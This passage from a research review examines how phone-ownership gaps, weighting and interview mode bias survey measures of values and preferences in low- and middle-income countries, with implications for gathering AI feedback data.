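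The main advantage of a call list is that analysts already know a lot about the households that never answered. They can compare these households with those that did answer on spending, household size or the education of the household head, and weight the responses accordingly. Ambel and colleagues found that this weighting removed a substantial part of the bias between households, but not all of it.

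Correcting for which household member responds is harder. Brubaker and colleagues applied propensity weighting to individual adults, using traits such as age, sex, schooling, phone ownership and position in the family. The gaps below are the differences, in percentage points, between respondents and all people aged 15 and over, before any weighting and after this weighting.

| | Ethiopia | Malawi | Nigeria | Uganda |
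|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −14 → −15 | −14 → +4 | −24 → −7 | −4 → +4 |
| Aged 15 to 24 | −23 → −12 | −27 → −19 | −26 → −10 | −30 → −21 |
| Heads of household | +46 → +21 | +45 → +10 | +50 → +12 | +37 → +7 |
| Phone owners | +51 → +23 | +52 → +26 | +15 → +6 | +32 → +19 |

Most gaps shrank a good deal, but few disappeared, and the estimates became less precise. The World Bank's standard household weights had done worse. In Ethiopia, they widened the shortfall of women from 14 to 24 points, perhaps because they gave more weight to poor rural households where a man had answered.

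The model that produced the weights included all the traits in the table, so this was another easy test. For a harder one, Brubaker and colleagues used a later round in Malawi and Nigeria in which the respondent reported on the work of every adult in the household. In Malawi, 61 per cent of adults had worked in the past week. The rate among respondents was 20 points higher with the household weights and 15 points higher with the individual weights. In Nigeria, the individual weights reduced the gap from 12 points to 5.

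Dialling a household's numbers in random order didn't solve the problem either. In Malawi, 79 per cent of respondents reached this way were heads of household. Nearly 60 per cent of phone owners were heads, and in about a third of the interviews the person who answered passed the phone to someone else. Brubaker and colleagues conclude that interviewers should choose one adult at random from the household and ask for that person.

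### People who depend on a relative's phone

Asking for a particular person helps only if that person can come to the phone. Elkasabi (2025), in *Proxy Coverage of Mobile Phone Surveys in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, measured how many people aged 15 to 49 have no phone but live with someone who does. Across eight countries, the share ranged from 13 per cent in Nepal and Côte d'Ivoire to 25 per cent in Tanzania and Mozambique. Elkasabi and Khan (2023) studied the same group earlier, using data from 36 countries, in *The evolution of mobile-phone surveys in low- and middle-income countries*.

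Far fewer people live in a home with no phone. They made up less than 3 per cent of the age group in six of the eight countries, 8 per cent in Tanzania and 20 per cent in Mozambique. In Kenya, 87 per cent of the people without a phone lived with someone who had one.

The people who depend on a relative's phone are mostly wives, daughters and sons. Compared with owners, they are more often women and tend to be younger, poorer, more rural and less able to read. In Kenya, wives are more likely than grown-up children to have their own phone, while in Senegal grown-up children are more likely to have one. Elkasabi recommends that survey teams treat a phone as a way to reach the whole household, which would add 13 to 25 percentage points to their coverage.

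That gain is an upper limit, because people who live with a phone owner may not be allowed to use the phone. *Coverage bias* (Suich, Yap and Pham, 2021) draws on private, face-to-face interviews that asked about permission. In two districts of South Sulawesi, Indonesia, 59 per cent of people aged 16 and over owned a phone, 14 per cent could use somebody else's and 26 per cent had no phone they could use. The share with no phone they could use was 49 per cent among people with no schooling and 61 per cent among those aged 65 and over. In South Africa, it was only 7 per cent of the whole sample.

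People also borrow devices to go online. In 2024 Afrobarometer phoned people in seven African countries who had a mobile phone and said they used the internet. *Africans are increasingly online* (Sunderland, Torsu and Asunka, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of them usually went online with a relative's phone or computer. In Benin the figure was 26 per cent.

### Whether phone owners differ after adjustment

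Researchers can use a face-to-face survey that includes people without phones to test whether leaving them out biases a result. They recalculate the result without those people and see how much it changes. Since everyone answered face to face, any change comes from coverage rather than interview mode.

*Measuring under-5 mortality and fertility through mobile phone surveys* compared women with and without phones, using the answers of 534,536 women from Demographic and Health Surveys in 34 countries. In the median country, the fertility rate was 48 per cent higher among women without a phone than among owners, and the death rate of their children under five was 29 per cent higher. The fertility difference exceeded one child per woman in 25 countries.

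Weighting the phone owners to match all women on age, schooling, residence, wealth and marital status corrected the figures for child deaths in every country except Nigeria, but did not correct those for births in 12 of the 34 countries. Owners were also more likely to use modern contraception in most of the countries where the two groups differed, and a difference remained after adjustment in 20 countries.

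The study's explanation is that people have more control over births than over illness, so births depend more on preferences, which age, schooling and wealth only partly capture. If that is right, it is a problem for anyone weighting an online sample to measure values, because value surveys are almost entirely about preferences.

Another possible explanation is that the adjustment was too coarse. It divided women into only two levels of wealth and three of schooling, so phone owners in the "poor" group may have been less poor than the other women in it. Finer categories might remove more of the difference. Estimates no longer differed significantly from those for all women when the covered group also included women whose household head had a phone. Reaching all of these women by phone would require the head to hand it over every time.

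The bias was smaller for adult deaths. *Sample selection bias in adult mortality estimates from mobile phone surveys* (Ahmed, Romero-Prieto and colleagues, 2024) estimated the chance that a 15-year-old would die before turning 60, using surveys from 25 countries in which women reported whether their brothers and sisters were still alive. In 20 countries, the estimate from phone owners was about the same as the estimate from all women. The largest downward error was in Burundi, where only 24 per cent of women had a phone and the estimate from phone owners was 20 per cent too low.

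Weighting made the remaining differences statistically insignificant but did not eliminate them. In the four countries where estimates based on phone owners had understated mortality, the weighted figures were still well below those for all women. In Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Cameroon and Senegal, weighting moved the estimate slightly further from the full-sample figure.

One likely reason the bias was small is that respondents were reporting their siblings' deaths. A woman with a phone in the capital may have brothers who farm and have no phone, so her report partly covers people like those the phone survey misses. Opinion surveys don't get this wider coverage, because each respondent reports only her own views.

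### Values among people online and offline

No one seems to have published the same test on values. Suich and colleagues say that few studies of people with and without phones go beyond demographic traits. The closest evidence comes from Africa and concerns corruption and democracy.

BBG's *Africa — On and Off the Data Highway*, an undated report from the body that then oversaw US international broadcasting, compared people who had access to online news with those who did not. On an index of perceived corruption, the online group scored 70 against the others' 55 in Côte d'Ivoire, and 60 against 45 in Ethiopia. Neither comparison appears to adjust for schooling or residence, so the 15-point gaps may reflect education and city living more than internet access. The index also measures a belief about officials, which people with different values can share.

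In *(Mis-)information technology*, Cariolle, Elkhateeb and Maurel (2022) used Afrobarometer interviews collected between 2011 and 2018 to try to separate the effect of online news from the traits of people who choose to read it. They used an instrumental variable, something that changes people's internet use but has no other connection with their opinions. Across 25 countries, they report, getting news online reduced people's demand for democracy and made them see their country as less democratic. A later version, *Misinformation technology*, extended the analysis to 35 countries, reached the same conclusion, and attributed part of the effect to a loss of trust in government.

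If going online itself changes what people want from their government, ordinary weighting can't correct for it. But the estimate depends on the instrumental variable being linked to opinion only through internet use, and it covers only one use of the internet. It also doesn't measure the total difference in opinion between people online and offline. People online tend to have more schooling, and if schooling makes people more favourable to democracy, that could partly offset the effect of going online.

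Data for a direct test already exist. Between late 2016 and late 2018, Afrobarometer conducted more than 45,800 face-to-face interviews in 34 countries and recorded who owned a phone and who used the internet. The same round included a special set of questions on gender equality (Afrobarometer, 2023). The World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys also ask about internet use alongside questions on religion or gender roles.

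More recent interviews would be better, because the online population has changed. Sunderland and colleagues report that in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025, 50 per cent of adults used the internet at least a few times a week and another 10 per cent less often. At Afrobarometer's minimum of 1,200 interviews per country, that leaves about 18,000 respondents who were not online.

An analyst would first calculate, for each country and question, how the answers of internet users differ from those of the full sample. This difference is the coverage bias that an online survey would have even if every internet user answered it. The analyst would then weight the internet users to match the full sample on age, sex, schooling and residence, and calculate the difference again. Any remaining difference is bias that ordinary weighting can't correct. Repeating both steps for phone owners would show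 how much switching from online forms to voice calls could reduce this bias.

Estimates from a single country would be rough. With 1,200 interviews split evenly between people online and offline, chance can produce a difference of nearly six percentage points between the two groups, and somewhat more because Afrobarometer interviews people in clusters of eight. Pooling 38 countries reduces this to about one point. The analysis should still report countries separately where it can, because offline people might be more religious than online people in one country and less religious in another, and an average would hide these differences.

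Suppose that, after weighting, offline people are still 10 points more likely than internet users to say that men make better political leaders. In a country where half of adults are online, a weighted online survey would understate agreement with that view by 5 points. The same survey might be almost exactly right on another question, such as whether people prefer elections to military rule. Developers could therefore spend their offline interview budget on the topics where the two groups differ.

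The test would probably understate the problem for AI feedback, because annotation panels reach only some internet users. Afrobarometer also has too few unschooled respondents in Nigeria, so the offline group in the data would have more schooling than offline Nigerians do. Before running the test, an analyst could weight that group to match the official household survey, assuming the unschooled people Afrobarometer reached think like those it missed.

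## Experiments that change how the question is asked

### Why chance must assign the mode

An in-person survey and an online survey of the same country can disagree because different people answered or because the mode changed their answers. Comparing finished surveys rarely shows which cause is responsible. Each of the four pandemic-era projects that Innovations for Poverty Action compared combined one way of recruiting people with one way of questioning them. If Facebook's respondents had seemed less religious than Afrobarometer's, Facebook users might really have been less religious, or people might have admitted doubts more readily online than to an interviewer in person. Letting respondents choose their mode doesn't help, because those who choose a screen probably read more easily than those who ask for a call.

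In a randomised mode trial, the researcher recruits one sample of people who could answer in either mode and randomly assigns each person to one. On average, the groups are alike in schooling, income and opinions, and in traits nobody has measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the mode caused the difference.

*Call Me Maybe* (Garlick, Orkin and Quinn, 2016) describes such a trial in Soweto, a township near Johannesburg. The researchers first interviewed 895 owners of very small businesses in person. They grouped the owners by sex, number of employees, trade and location, then randomly assigned those within each group to weekly phone interviews, weekly visits or a visit every fourth week. For 12 weeks, they used the same 20-minute questionnaire for all owners, paid them the same amount per interview and made at most three attempts to reach them. They also randomly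 assigned interviewers to phone or in-person work.

At the end, interviewers visited everyone in person. This last round helps separate changes in reporting from changes in the businesses themselves. If owners report lower profits by phone but not at the final visit, phone interviewing probably changed only what they reported.

Every owner in the trial had a mobile phone, so the results can't show how people without one would answer.

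Random assignment also loses much of its value when many people stop answering. The World Bank commissioned the polling firm Gallup to test text messages, recorded voice calls and live calls in Peru and Honduras, with face-to-face interviews as the benchmark. The survey catalogue IHSN lists 1,510 households in the Honduran data. Garlick and colleagues report that Gallup's completion rate fell from 59 per cent of interviews in the first round to 50 per cent in the sixth in Honduras, and from 33 to 25 per cent in Peru. More people dropped out when they got texts or recorded calls than when an interviewer rang.

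*Mobile Research Methods*, which reports the pilot's results, concludes that short, frequent mobile phone surveys can produce high-quality data quickly. That may be true of the people who kept answering. But two thirds of the Peruvian interviews are missing, so differences between the modes could again be due to who answered.

Some people drop out because the survey mode is hard to use. Henderson and Rosenbaum note in *Remote Surveying in a Pandemic* that Gallup's text surveys required people to type 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no". They also mention recorded calls that repeated an unanswered question three times and then hung up. In the studies they reviewed, a completed interview cost about $12 by live call and $5 by recorded voice, but live calls had response rates more than 250 per cent higher.

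### Questions of fact

In Soweto, interviewing owners by phone rather than in person made little difference to most answers. Reported sales, costs and profits were similar, although the trial was large enough to detect quite small differences. The clearest exception was the number of hours owners said the business had been open the day before, which was 0.42 standard deviations lower by phone than in the monthly visits. Garlick and colleagues suggest that owners may have wanted to seem hard-working to a visitor. *Call Me Maybe* (Garlick, Orkin and Quinn, 2020), the journal version, also reports that each owner's answers to several questions varied more from week to week by phone.

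Interviewers rated phone respondents as honest 38 percentage points less often than owners who were visited monthly, and as careful 27 points less often. Yet profits reported by phone matched sales minus costs at least as well as profits reported during visits. Feedback projects that discard work based on a supervisor's impression could therefore unfairly penalise one mode of data collection.

A longer questionnaire gave a very different result in Addis Ababa. Abate, de Brauw and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring consumption over the phone*, randomly assigned 895 households to a phone call or a visit and interviewed 797 of them. Interviewers asked whether the household had eaten each of 118 foods in the past week and, if so, on how many days and how much. They then asked about other spending. Phone and in-person interviews both took a little over 40 minutes.

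Reported consumption per person was 23 per cent lower in phone interviews than in person. The researchers had set the poverty line so that 16.8 per cent of people in the in-person sample were poor, matching the official figures for the city. With the same line, the poverty rate in the phone sample was 17 percentage points higher, or double the in-person rate.

To test whether fatigue was responsible, Abate and colleagues also randomised the order of the food groups. Mango was the 5th item in one version and the 73rd in the other. An item's position made no difference in person, but by phone, moving an item to its later position lowered the reported value by about 12 per cent. Answers about whether the household had eaten the food at all showed no such drop, so people seem to have saved effort on the harder questions about quantity.

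The phone error was larger for big households and smaller for those whose head had more schooling. A single correction for everyone would therefore leave some groups looking poorer than they are. A single correction could also misrepresent some groups in feedback collected by phone if tiredness affects some annotators more than others.

Questions about values resemble the yes/no items, which worked well by phone, in that they don't require respondents to estimate a quantity, such as how many kilos of rice their family ate. Choosing between two long answers takes more memory and concentration, so the quantity questions may be a better guide to preference data, although neither trial tested this.

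### Experiences people may hide

People asked about violence may know the answer but not want to say it. In an audio self-interview, the respondent hears recorded questions through headphones and answers by tapping a symbol on a tablet. The interviewer can't see the answer, nobody nearby can hear the question, and the respondent doesn't need to read.

von Russdorf, Ahlborn and colleagues (2024), in *A sound methodology*, tested this method in Ethiopia after the outbreak of the Tigray war. They randomly assigned nine questions about the conflict to an interviewer or a recording and analysed the answers of 129 people. Those who heard the recording reported about one more experience on average, compared with 1.7 in the face-to-face group. They were also 18 percentage points more likely to report at least one, although with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to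 32 points.

A survey method that produces more reports isn't necessarily more accurate. Park, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Private but Misunderstood?*, asked 2,998 women in rural Malawi and Liberia about violence by their partners. When an interviewer asked the questions, 20 per cent of the Malawian women and 38 per cent of the Liberian women reported emotional, physical or sexual violence in the past year. Audio self-interviews raised these figures by 13 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

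But the women also answered some simple questions on the tablet. Between 2 and 5 per cent answered "no" to "Are you a woman?", and about 15 per cent said it had not rained in their village in the past year. Some may have taken the rain question to mean enough rain. Park and colleagues also included four other harmless questions, such as whether the woman had been to market in the past week, and randomised whether an interviewer or the recording asked them. The mode changed the answers to three of these questions in Malawi and two in Liberia, even though the women had little reason to hide, say, a trip to the market.

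Misunderstanding alone can produce a rise in reported violence. Suppose a share g of respondents tap "yes" or "no" at random, and a share p of people would truthfully answer "yes". The reported share is then

(1 − g) × p + g × 50%

which moves the result by g × (50% − p). In Malawi, an average of 7 per cent of women answered "yes" to each violence question when an interviewer asked, and the recording added 5 points. Random tapping by 12 per cent of the women would be enough to cause that.

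Answers to the simple questions suggest that this many women may have been confused. In Malawi, 16 per cent got at least one of the three easiest questions wrong. Someone tapping at random would get all three right one time in eight, so random tapping by about 18 per cent of the women would produce that failure rate. Screening out the women who failed didn't solve the problem, because the survey mode still changed the answers to harmless questions among those who passed. Park and colleagues (2025) warn again in the journal version that misunderstanding tends to push reported violence up.

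Random tapping fits the Ethiopian results less well. The share of people who reported experiencing physical violence rose by 17 points from 11 per cent, which would require 44 per cent of respondents to tap at random. That much random tapping should also have added about 20 points to the share who said someone had asked or forced them to commit violence, but that share rose by only 1.5 points from 5 per cent.

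The Ethiopian trial has another weakness. Interviewers asked first whether something had happened and then whether the conflict had caused it, while the recording combined both in one question. A listener who missed the end of the recorded question could have reported violence unrelated to the war.

Other trials of audio self-interviews also had mixed results. Park and colleagues cite higher reporting of partner violence than with face-to-face interviews in Senegal, but similar reporting in Rwanda and Nigeria.

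More complicated privacy methods can cause even larger errors. In the rural Philippines, *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics* compared spoken answers, answers that respondents entered themselves and a "forced choice" method. In forced choice, a random event such as a private die roll determines whether each respondent gives a fixed answer or tells the truth, so no single answer reveals anything. The analyst then subtracts the expected number of fixed answers.

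The sensitive question was about reporting insurgents to the police, but the trial also asked whether people had finished high school, as about half of the area's adults had. *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics* reports an estimate of 52 per cent for both spoken and self-entered answers. The estimate for forced choice was only 26 per cent, probably because many people didn't follow the instructions. A feedback project could include a similar check in every mode by asking people to choose between a sensible answer and nonsense.

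### Attitudes

Attitudes can't be checked against an official figure or simple fact, and fewer trials measure them. *Using MP3 Players in Surveys* (2013) compared five ways of asking about caste in rural India. In one, respondents listened through earphones to statements, each in the voice of someone like themselves, marked their responses on a sheet with simple shapes, and put the sheet into a bolted ballot box. According to the University of Michigan's account of the procedure, pictures such as a clock or a scale replaced question numbers so that people who couldn't read could find their place.

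The earphone method produced significantly more socially undesirable answers than a face-to-face interview with the same questions. Comparison with the other procedures suggests that earphones helped by keeping relatives and neighbours from hearing the questions. Hiding answers from the interviewer may therefore not be enough if other people can hear what is being asked.

In a trial in Benin, two ways of asking the same questions produced very large differences in women's answers about gender norms. Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux (2024), in *Measuring Norms and Enumerator Effects*, surveyed 847 rural women. Interviewers questioned 321 of them individually. The other 526 attended group sessions where someone read each question aloud and each woman answered privately on her own tablet, with pictures beside the options.

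Women in the group sessions were 27 percentage points more likely to say that housework is a woman's job and 38 points more likely to say that a wife's own business slows down her husband's farming. They were also 36 points less likely to say they decided how to spend their own money. If the private answers are closer to what the women think, the standard interview greatly overstated support for equality.

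Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux also calculated how much of the variation in answers they could explain by knowing which interviewer a woman had. It was less than 10 per cent for facts such as her number of children, but between 20 and 50 per cent for many questions on gender norms and household decisions. Part of this may reflect real differences between villages if interviewers worked in different ones. But the answers that varied most by interviewer also changed with the mode, while the factual answers stayed about the same. Confusion over the tablets is therefore less likely to be the main reason for the change, though an opinion question can be harder to follow than one about children.

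The random draw that assigned the mode also decided which women received training and a farming subsidy, and the group sessions took place just before the training began. Women expecting a subsidy from a development agency would have had a reason to give answers the agency might like. If they assumed it favoured equality, this would have made the gap smaller.

Attendance is a more serious concern, because about 22 per cent of the women invited to group sessions didn't take part, compared with 4 per cent of those due for an individual interview. If everyone who attended a group session would also have answered an interviewer at home, the women missing only from the sessions would be about 18 in every 100 women interviewed at home. Even if all of them held egalitarian views, their absence could explain at most 18 points, which is less than any of the three differences.

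Privacy can also make it easier not to answer, so a private mode may replace polite answers with missing ones. In Benin, women were much more likely to answer an optional question on domestic violence when an interviewer asked it. Young Lives' *Asking Difficult Questions* (2025) reports skip rates below 13 per cent for most sections of audio self-interviews in Ethiopia and India, but in India 21 per cent gave no answer on abortion and 35 per cent gave none on LGBTQ+ people. With 35 per cent missing, the true level of support could lie anywhere in a 35-point range.

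These trials give good reason to expect mode effects on values, but they covered caste and gender, topics on which respondents can easily guess what an educated interviewer would approve of. They do not show whether answers about thrift, obedience or trust would shift too. The direction of the shift could also depend on the interviewer. Respondents may give egalitarian answers to someone from a development agency and pious ones to someone from a religious charity.

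None of these trials randomised whose phone a person used, so the effect of borrowing a phone also has to be inferred. The Indian earphone result suggests that a woman using her husband's phone may answer as if he could hear her.

### Order and repetition

People who read a list of options tend to favour the first ones, because they may stop once one seems good enough, while people who hear the list tend to favour the last ones, which are freshest in memory.

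In the audio interviews in Malawi and Liberia, women heard the questions and answered by choosing among pictures. Park and colleagues randomised whether "yes" or "no" was at the top of the screen. In Malawi, women chose "yes" more often when it was at the top for two of the four harmless questions. The researchers found no such effect in Liberia, and none on the violence questions in either country.

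Presenting answers in a fixed order could seriously distort preference data. Suppose 70 per cent of people in two countries prefer answer A to answer B when they pay attention. In one country people hear the answers, and one in five always picks the last. In the other people read them, and one in five always picks the first. If A always comes first, it gets 56 per cent of the choices from the listeners and 76 per cent from the readers, a 20-point difference between countries with the same preferences.

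Randomising the order gives 66 per cent choosing A in both countries. This removes the false difference between countries but not the noise, because people who choose by position now split evenly between A and B. A reward model would score A 0.66 points above B instead of 0.85. A country with more such people would also seem more divided than it is.

Respondents can also save effort by straight-lining, which means giving the same response to a whole series of questions. Value surveys encourage this when they put many statements in a row with the same answer scale. In preference tasks, the equivalent is choosing the first answer every time, which is easy to spot if the order is randomised. According to Garlick and colleagues, experiments comparing phone and in-person interviews, mostly in rich countries, have found little sign that phone surveys worsen straight-lining, acquiescence or order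 effects, though researchers have long suspected that they do. The differences the experiments did find were mainly on open-ended questions and on questions that work best with something to look at, which would include comparing two 300-word answers.

Projects can test for fatigue as Abate and colleagues did, by giving each person the same comparisons in a different random order. If answers move towards a 50–50 split late in phone sessions but not late in on-screen sessions, the phone respondents are probably getting tired.

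### Asking a random subsample in both modes

Feedback projects that want to include people who can't read or have no internet will often use different modes in different countries. Suppose interviewers in one country read out the two answers about the widowed mother, and 70 per cent of people choose the one that emphasises a daughter's duty. In another country people read the answers on a screen, and 55 per cent choose it. The 15-point gap may reflect a cultural difference, but some people may also have chosen duty because an interviewer was listening.

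To find out, the project can randomly set aside 500 people from the second country's sample before they see the task and have interviewers give it to them in person. If 65 per cent of them choose duty, the survey mode accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points. The remaining 5 have a margin of error of about 5, assuming 1,000 interviews in the first country, so the two countries may not differ. Without this check, a reward model for the second country would give the duty answer a reward lead of 0.20 instead of 0.62 only because people answered on a screen.

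The common mode should be one everybody can use, usually speech. Moving people in the first country to a screen would leave out those who can't read, and the mode effect among readers may not apply to them.

For a single question, the corrected difference is the difference between the two sets of in-person answers, so the screen answers add nothing. They become useful when a project has hundreds of comparisons, because it can measure the mode effect on a few questions about family duty, for example, and apply the average to the rest. This assumes the effect is similar for all of them and for different kinds of people, which was not true of household size or schooling in Addis Ababa.

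The same people can also answer in both modes. Suppose 15 per cent choose duty only with the interviewer, 5 per cent choose it only on the screen, and the rest give the same answer both times. Asking 300 people twice would measure this 10-point mode effect as precisely as asking two separate groups of 750. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide part of the effect. Randomising which mode comes first and leaving a few weeks between the two would reduce this problem.

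A similar check improves the combination of a large online sample with a small household survey. The interviewer can hand a tablet to a random half of the household survey's online adults. The results might look like this:

| Online adults | How they answer | Choose the duty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel volunteers | Screen | 70% |
| Randomly selected | Tablet, alone | 64% |
| Randomly selected | Interviewer | 74% |

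The volunteers choose duty 6 points more often than other online adults who answer on a screen, but answering on a screen lowers the figure by 10 points, so the two errors partly cancel. Without the tablet group, the analyst would see only the figures of 70 and 74 per cent and might conclude that the volunteers were nearly typical of people online.

The groups need to be fairly large. With 10,000 volunteers and 200 randomly selected people in each group, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the mode effect and 7 points for the difference between volunteers and others. With 800 people in each group, the margins would fall to about 4.5 and 3.4 points.

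## Measuring values among people with little schooling

### What a rating scale requires

Many questionnaires on values and personality consist of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who left school at eight may never have answered a question in this form. To rate the statement "I am an original person", a farmer has to decide what counts as original, recall many unrelated occasions, form an overall view of herself and turn it into one of five grades. In conversation she might say "sometimes" or tell a story about how she fixed her pump, but neither answer is an option on the scale.

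Reversed statements add another step to answering. Questionnaire designers mix statements such as "I do a thorough job" with opposites such as "I tend to be lazy". To describe herself as very hard-working, the farmer must strongly disagree that she is lazy.

Designers accept this complication because reversed statements expose acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10 per cent in human surveys. One possible cause is deference to whoever seems to be responsible for the questionnaire, which an official-looking visitor could easily increase.

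Suppose a woman gives 5 (strongly agree) to "I stay relaxed in stressful situations" and 4 (agree) to "I get nervous easily". Someone with no tendency to say yes should average 3, the midpoint, across two opposite statements. She averages 4.5, so analysts treat the extra 1.5 as acquiescence and subtract it from both answers, leaving 3.5 and 2.5. She is then scored as slightly calmer than the midpoint. If the questionnaire had included only the first statement, she would have received the highest possible score for calmness.

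Yes-saying also distorts the relations between questions. Write T for how calm a person is and A for her tendency to agree. Her answer to the "relaxed" statement is then T + A, and her answer to the "nervous" statement is −T + A. The analyst flips the "nervous" answer so that a high number means calm, which gives T − A. If T and A are unrelated, the covariance between the two calmness scores is

variance of T − variance of A

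When people differ more in how readily they say yes than in how calm they are, a question about calmness correlates negatively with a reverse-scored one, and the two seem to measure opposite things. Statements about calmness and piety may correlate only because the same people say yes to both.

The correction treats contradictory answers the same way whatever caused them. A woman who misheard both statements, or agreed with everything to end the visit sooner, is scored as if she held a moderate opinion. Contradictory answers may also be sincere, since a nurse can stay calm in an emergency and still worry about small things.

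### The same personality questions at home and online

The best evidence on how such scales work in poorer countries is about personality, but value surveys often use similar statements. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, examined questions on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Most earlier tests of these questions used people who fit that description, often students.

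Laajaj and colleagues assembled 29 surveys covering 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. They describe the surveys as face-to-face, although in some, respondents filled in the form themselves. They compared these with the answers of 198,356 people in 14 countries who had visited a non-commercial website to take a personality test.

If several statements all measure extraversion, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. Principal component analysis is a way of finding such groups of statements. It produces a few components, each a weighted sum of all the answers, that together account for as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call the weights loadings. The congruence coefficient measures how similar a component's loadings are in two populations. With x for the loadings in the United States and y for those in another country,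 it equals

Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

For example, if the American extraversion component has loadings of 0.8 for "talkative", 0.8 for "outgoing" and 0 for "thorough", and another country's has loadings of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, the coefficient is 0.72. A value of 1 means the loadings are in the same proportions, and 0 means they have nothing in common. By one rule of thumb, 0.85 to 0.94 counts as fair similarity, and values above 0.95 count as practically identical.

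The table gives averages for 15 statements, three per trait, after correction for acquiescence. Twenty-three of the surveys included all 15.

| | Surveys | Website | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between statements on the same trait | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between statements on different traits | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Congruence with the United States | 0.73 | 0.90 | – |
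| Datasets with every statement in the expected group | 2 of 23 | 10 of 14 | 1 of 1 |

In the surveys, statements on the same trait were only slightly more closely related than statements on different traits. On average, about four of the 15 statements fell in the wrong group. The true resemblance to the American components may be even weaker, because Laajaj and colleagues first rotated each country's components to fit the American ones as closely as possible. Congruence with the American components was higher online than in interviews in Ghana (0.97 versus 0.68) and Vietnam (0.98 versus 0.69). Sri Lanka was an exception, with lower congruence online (0.64) than in interviews (0.71).

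The surveys looked even worse without the correction for acquiescence. In 17 cases across ten countries, a statement correlated negatively with other statements on the same trait, as the formula predicts when yes-saying varies more than the trait. Only one such case remained after the correction.

Taking such data at face value can lead to false conclusions about a country. American studies find that conscientious people earn more, but Laajaj and colleagues found that conscientiousness did not significantly predict income in 10 of the 14 countries where they checked. Diligence may pay less where good jobs are scarce, or the scores may not have measured diligence, since the statements meant to measure conscientiousness were the ones most often placed in the wrong group.

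### Why the interviews gave muddier results

Culture may explain the gap if the five traits don't describe people in these countries. Laajaj and colleagues think it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the website's data came from the same countries and mostly fitted the model. But the website offered the test only in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, and 81 per cent of its visitors had been to college, so its data show little about Ghanaians who speak only Twi. Language alone doesn't explain the gap well, since it was about as large in countries such as Colombia, where interviewers used a language that the website also offered.

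Schooling seems a more likely cause, but the most direct check did not confirm it. In the World Bank surveys that make up 14 of the 23 datasets, 25 per cent of respondents had been to college. When Laajaj and colleagues limited the analysis to those 9,747 people, average congruence stayed at 0.73, and answers to statements about the same trait were no more closely related than before.

Schooling may still matter in other ways. Within countries, people with weaker reading skills were more likely to agree with statements that contradicted each other. Regions with lower average reading scores also had lower congruence, but this pattern was no longer significant after accounting for differences between countries.

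Some of the measurement error came from interviewers. Differences between interviewers explained 5.3 per cent of the variation in trait scores on average, and up to 25 per cent in some regions. These estimates account for differences between areas, but some of the remaining variation may reflect which people each interviewer was assigned within an area. Two surveys avoided this problem by assigning interviewers at random, and in those surveys interviewer differences explained 9 per cent of the variation in Kenya and 3 per cent in Colombia. An interviewer might affect scores by nodding at a diligent-sounding answer, or by choosing a point on the response scale herself when a farmer says "sometimes".

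If interviewers were the main cause, letting people answer alone should improve the answers. Laajaj and colleagues tested this with 330 Colombian farmers who had finished primary school. They randomly chose about 40 per cent to answer 22 statements aloud to an interviewer and gave the rest the same statements on paper. Every measure of quality was somewhat better on paper, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only roughly 130 farmers interviewed and 200 answering on paper, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even the paper answers were less orderly than those from the website.

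The remaining possibility is that the gap comes from who visited the website. Unlike farmers whom an interviewer interrupts at work, these visitors had looked for a personality test and got their results immediately, so they had a reason to answer carefully. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* also suggests that online respondents in poorer countries may be better at giving coherent answers to questionnaires. Age doesn't seem to explain the gap, because visitors aged 26 to 48 gave equally orderly answers.

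Laajaj and colleagues don't single out one cause, and their data can't separate the effects of motivation, practice and the screen itself. But the college check and the Colombian trial both cast doubt on the idea that everyone understood the website's questions and only the interviews spoiled the data. Clean online data may largely reflect who volunteers. For the same reason, a task may not work for paid annotators' neighbours even if the annotators agree with one another and pass consistency checks.

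Bühler, Sharma and Stein (2020) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Validation of the Big Five model in rural developing economies*. They analysed the answers of 3,811 people in rural Thailand and Vietnam and found five components, which they consider similar enough to the Big Five for researchers to use the questions there. Yet their numbers are close to those that worried Laajaj and colleagues. Statements on the same trait had an average correlation of 0.21, and the largest component mixed openness and conscientiousness with being kind and sociable.

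Bühler and colleagues also compared the answers that the same 933 Thais gave in 2017 and 2019. Average scores barely changed, but the correlation between people's scores in the two years was only 0.21 to 0.25. So the questions may be adequate for describing the average villager but poor at distinguishing between villagers. The correlations rose when the researchers excluded people whose answers had changed by more than two points, but removing the largest changes would raise them in any dataset. Men and people with more schooling changed their answers less.

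Results for other countries are also mixed. The Mongolian paper cites a study of nearly representative samples from 19 countries in which a short Big Five questionnaire worked acceptably everywhere but was less reliable where educational achievement was lower. It also cites evidence that a leading model of human values, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, fits less well in less developed societies.

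### Portraits instead of abstract values

Schwartz's model has ten basic values, such as tradition, security, power and self-direction. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, so a person who cares a great deal about tradition tends to care less about excitement. In his original questionnaire, respondents rate 56 values, such as "social justice", by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. Schwartz (2023) acknowledges in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that people with little or no schooling had difficulty with this questionnaire.

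The Portrait Values Questionnaire replaces the list with short descriptions of people. One describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and another describes a woman who likes to think up new ideas. The respondent rates how much each person is like her, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". She doesn't have to define "power" or "creativity", or know that the questions are about values. The designers simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The 21-item version for the European Social Survey takes about five or six minutes.

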